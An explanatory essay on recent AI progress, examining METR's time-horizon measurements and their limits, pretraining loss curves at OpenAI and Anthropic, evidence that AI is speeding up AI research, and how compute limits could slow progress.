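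*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a new set of evaluations that METR published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially. That is some evidence against a plateau in mid-2026. But METR had changed the tasks again, and the two forecasts had been diverging for less than five months.

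### What does the line measure?

Mythos Preview brought METR's old set of tasks close to its limit. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and The Decoder reports that METR doesn't give precise estimates above that level. When a test scored in percent has too few hard questions, scores bunch up near the top. On METR's test, the uncertainty intervals widen instead, because few tasks are hard enough to show where the model starts to fail. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the early estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

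The results also depend on tasks that the models should find easy. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, including those it had failed, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without those failures, the fitted curve could drop more steeply, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

The long tasks also have weak timings. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. METR concedes that a systematic error in those estimates could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025. Another critique, *How to game the METR plot*, points out that the leading models' horizons rose from one hour to four hours that year, a range with just 14 tasks. The 2026 expansion more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, but didn't supply human times for most of them.

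Even with perfect timings, doubling the task length wouldn't always mean the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes, then rises almost in a straight line. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

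Nguyen and Fithian's finding concerns how much ability each step on the chart represents, and they don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. Some of the rapid growth in 2024 fell within the flat region, as the horizon rose from about 6 minutes for GPT-4o in May to about 40 minutes for o1 in December. But the rise to 12 hours by February 2026 came after that region, so it can't explain the whole speed-up.

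Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units that always stand for the same increase in ability, as degrees on a thermometer do for temperature. The shape of a graph may therefore depend partly on the choice of measure. People can reasonably call the growth of METR's time horizon exponential, but that doesn't show that AI's underlying ability is growing exponentially.

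In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis object to the measure itself, calling its mixture of human time and 50% accuracy arbitrary. They argue that GPT-4 could have a 30-second horizon on one reasonable set of word-counting and question-answering tasks and a 20-minute horizon on another. They also note that the graph covers only software tasks.

METR agrees with much of this. It found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when AI models had to operate a computer by sight. It also warns that a 50% horizon of two hours doesn't mean people can hand over all two-hour tasks, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

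METR gives partly practical reasons for using 50%. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect AI would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero. METR can estimate an 80% horizon, and says its trend is very similar to the 50% trend. But the 80% horizon is much shorter. Opus 4.6's was about 70 minutes, compared with 12 hours at 50%.

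METR also argues that the long-run slope matters more than any model's exact horizon. This is a good answer to the objection that the exact horizons are arbitrary, as long as the choice of tasks changes all horizons by a similar factor. The argument is less convincing for the recent trend, since METR's change of tasks made that trend much steeper.

The gap also looks large in ordinary research work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For this comparison, Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, into METR horizons instead of using direct METR measurements, and the conversion may account for part of the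 gap. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than in extrapolations of METR's chart, which suggests that the slope may differ as well as the level.

METR's November evaluations included tasks that call for more judgment. In one, AI models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff scored the results. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of the designs useful.

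## What could make AI progress speed up or slow down?

AI models improve when labs train them with more compute or use compute more efficiently. If the pace of either changes, the trends in what models can do may change too. Researchers understand the link between compute and results best for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

### What a scaling law predicts

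Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". If the probability is 50%, the loss on that word is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If it is 90%, the loss is 0.11. The pretraining loss is the average of these losses over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text.

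A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as training grows. For compute it can be written as

loss = E + A·C^(−α)

where C is compute and E is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, because some text is unpredictable. A and α are constants, and α sets how quickly extra compute pays off. Labs fit such formulas to small training runs to predict how a much larger one will turn out.

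Multiplying compute by k multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by k^(−α). Halving that part therefore takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, wherever the lab starts. If α is 0.15, that is about 100 times. With E and A both set to 1 for illustration:

| Compute | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | |
| 10 | 0.71 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
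| 100 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 1.35 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.10 |

If compute grows tenfold every year, the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks by 29% every year, so the loss falls by a smaller amount each year. Steady exponential growth in compute should therefore produce a loss curve that flattens.

### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling faster in early 2026. In November 2026 the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5 in a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. All were measured on the same set of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that they met in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before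 then and at a rate of about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. This means the probability the models typically gave the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and at a rate of about 17% a year afterwards.

The figure of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now gives a range of four to ten, depending on how the lines are fitted.

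The scaling law shows how strange a sevenfold speed-up would be if pretraining had been improving normally before. Over a short period, the loss falls at a yearly rate of about

α · (loss − E) · ln g

where g is the factor by which effective compute grows in a year. Effective compute, as in Aschenbrenner's chart, counts better algorithms as if they were extra compute. For the loss to fall seven times as fast from the same level, ln g has to be seven times as large, which means raising g to the seventh power. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had been tripling every year, it would have had to start growing about 2,200-fold a year. But if it had been growing only 1.3-fold, then 6.3-fold a year would be enough. The break is much easier to explain if OpenAI's pretraining had hardly been improving.

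The fall in loss does seem to have stalled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, scored about the same as the later GPT-5.5, so the first part of the 2026 fall in loss only regained a level that OpenAI had already reached.

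gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a collection of short posts on the forum LessWrong, builds an explanation on this. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. By that time OpenAI also had far more compute than its last successful pretraining run had used, and could scale up several times in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out. On this account the steep line is a delayed part of the old trend, and the loss should go back to falling slowly once OpenAI has caught up.

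The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but grants that it's possible, since OpenAI admits that its set of held-out code is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one makes longer tokens, each is harder to predict, and the loss per token goes up even if the model is no worse. Without a correction, this would hide some of the progress made before 2026 and exaggerate the contrast with 2026. But the change couldn't have caused the steep fall in loss in 2026, which came long afterward.

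Anthropic's loss curve provides a partial check on OpenAI's. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published it on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it runs from the first Claude model to the latest internal ones. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, because each lab measures loss on its own data. Techkoll reports that METR also sees a faster fall at Anthropic in 2026, but a less clear one, and that this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had already been falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Anthropic's data make it less likely that the acceleration is purely an artefact, and they fit the idea that OpenAI was catching up. However, a stalled programme at OpenAI can't explain why progress also accelerated somewhat at Anthropic.

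A third possibility is that AI itself was doing more of the research. OpenAI's loss data can't show this, because faster research and delayed research would produce the same kind of line. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. He apparently doesn't regard the fall of 2026 as that burst.

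### Breaks in capability

A forecaster who watched only pretraining loss would have missed the largest recent change in what models can do. Lorica compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, one of the company's first reasoning models. Their pretraining losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from the results. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on that stage.

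Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted better than a single line on three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models started with a jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

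The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and labs haven't trained them for such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before the reasoning models, so a change in the trend would have been hard to detect.

Becker thought the similar break in time horizons might be luck, but he also suspected that the tests had come to resemble the tasks labs train on. Luck is less likely now that other measures show a break too, but Epoch AI's result doesn't rule out the second explanation. All three measures that sped up draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

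A 2025 comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* gave a reason to expect the faster growth to end. Labs had started with little reinforcement learning and were quickly raising it to the scale of pretraining. Once they had caught up, that source of extra growth would be gone. If that happened soon, the lasting effect would be to put progress less than a year ahead of the old trend. Time horizons had still not returned to the old growth rate by spring 2026.

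By then OpenAI's loss had started to fall steeply, but the ECI showed no matching change in trend. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers offered a hypothesis to explain this in a note on 5 December. Models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for instance to reason before answering. Gains in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss stays flat, and slower gains could offset the effect of a falling loss. AI progress can therefore have accelerated in 2024 by one measure and in 2026 by another.

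### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR found another break in the trend at Anthropic. The company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR measured this on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI and gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration was due to AI.

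Outsiders can't check the second claim. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published evidence can also be interpreted in other ways. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws the graph and finds that a one-time jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits the data quite well.

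A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger increase in the speed of research, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out roughly how large:

1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, the other being more training compute. If algorithms normally supply half the growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If they supply two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
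2. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as their own labour. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so making research 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, Cotra guesses that the necessary increase is about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. This agrees well with the earlier number, but that number depends on assumptions that could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and the staff's figure is their own impression of their work.

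The blogger nostalgebraist (2026), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a simpler reading, in which OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their rate of progress once, at different times. OpenAI's models led the index in 2024, so their acceleration appeared as the industry's. Anthropic's models show no break that year but show one of about the same size in late 2025, after which Anthropic took the lead. On this reading, the frontier didn't become four times as fast, as it would have if its speed had doubled twice. Nobody credited the 2024 break to AI coding agents, which weren't yet good enough, so nostalgebraist suggests that the second break may also be due to large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later.

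The timing makes this explanation plausible, and it doesn't depend on hidden evidence. But it explains when the speed-up started better than why it continues. METR accepts that several causes may have started the speed-up and considers AI the main cause only of the current pace. AI could be playing a large role even if Anthropic's line stays straight rather than getting steeper. Cotra argues that ideas keep getting harder to find, so AI would have to help more and more just to maintain the faster pace.

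Google DeepMind's account differs from both. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment. But in an interview published by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the recent gains. Unlike the October report, his remark isn't backed by figures. He may mean that AI's help kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, or the company may have changed its assessment.

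Lifland and colleagues, some of whom wrote *AI 2027*, have already based forecasts on METR's findings, which they take to mean that AI progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of such a speedup in November below 4%. They now expect that in 2027 AI will become so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. Their straight-line extension of the recent rate, which assumes no further acceleration, puts this at the end of 2027.

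Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that the findings are a reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but thinks they are weaker evidence about whether progress would then keep accelerating. It would do so only if better AI does more research, that research improves AI further, and each round is strong enough to speed up the next even if compute stays fixed. In Davidson's view, a doubling without a visible shortage of compute refutes the claim that such a shortage would stop acceleration from the start, but does not rule out a later shortage, which he always found more plausible.

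### What could slow it down?

The effect of a compute shortage would depend on how much of AI's progress comes from compute. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines algorithmic progress by how much less compute a lab needs to reach the same capability. This definition includes better data as well as better code. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates of their training compute have usually been too high.

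Newer data may even contribute more to training efficiency than newer training recipes. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplying these gains gives a 44-fold improvement over six years, or a little under twofold a year. Aschenbrenner had assumed about 3.2-fold a year. The experiments used at most 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than 10^26, so the results may not hold for the largest models.

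There is reason to think that slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses algorithmic improvements that are worth more the more compute a lab has. Switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about 6 at 10^15 operations, 28 at 10^17, and an estimated 91 at the scale on which researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. If many advances work this way, some of what people count as algorithmic progress happened only because compute was growing. Kaplan's view that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research is consistent with this.

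Money is one limit on compute. If a lab's compute quadruples every year while the price of compute falls by 30% a year, its spending has to grow 2.8-fold a year, which turns $1 billion into $172 billion over five years. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has depended on more expensive models, and that the price of reaching any given score has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. So if spending stopped growing, AI would still get cheaper quickly, but the best models would improve more slowly than they have.

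Electricity and chips are physical limits on AI progress. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible by 2030, with power and chip production as the tightest constraints. That is 2,000 times the size of the runs Kaplan describes, which would take five and a half years to grow that large even if they quadrupled every year. Single training runs at Anthropic therefore seem to have plenty of room to grow. But labs also need chips and power for experiments and for serving their users, which compete with training for the same supply. According to the 2025 comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, the current growth in training compute was expected to last until 2026, when the first one-gigawatt data centres for a single AI company would be finished. After that, keeping up the pace would mean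 building several times as much again.

AI can't easily remove these limits by working faster. O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that engineers with AI help can prepare an experiment in hours instead of days, but still have to wait for time on a cluster to test the idea. This reasonably explains where a bottleneck would appear, but O’Shei has no data showing that labs have reached it.

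### How long would a slowdown delay AI?

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker try to quantify how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress. In their model, an AI's time horizon depends on its training compute and the quality of its algorithms. Research to improve the algorithms also needs compute, and improvements get harder to find as the field advances. Compute and time horizons both grew at roughly constant exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. Combined with the model's assumptions, this implies that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

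For example, suppose that time horizons double every seven months while compute quadruples every year. If compute starts to double every year, its logarithm will grow half as fast, so time horizons will double every 14 months. Going from 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings, which would be a little over two years at the old rate and nearly four and a half at the new one.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its own compute, in which growth slows in later years. On those projections, AI would reach one-month tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than if the trend simply continued. The delay is small for near milestones and grows for more distant ones.

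The result assumes that research can't speed up without more compute, which rules out AI researchers improving algorithms faster and faster on a fixed supply of chips. METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence against this assumption if progress there really did double mainly because AI was doing more of the work. But the assumption could still hold in later years, when a shortage of compute for experiments could hold back a much larger number of AI researchers. The seven-year delay is best read as what happens if compute growth slows and AI can't make up for it.
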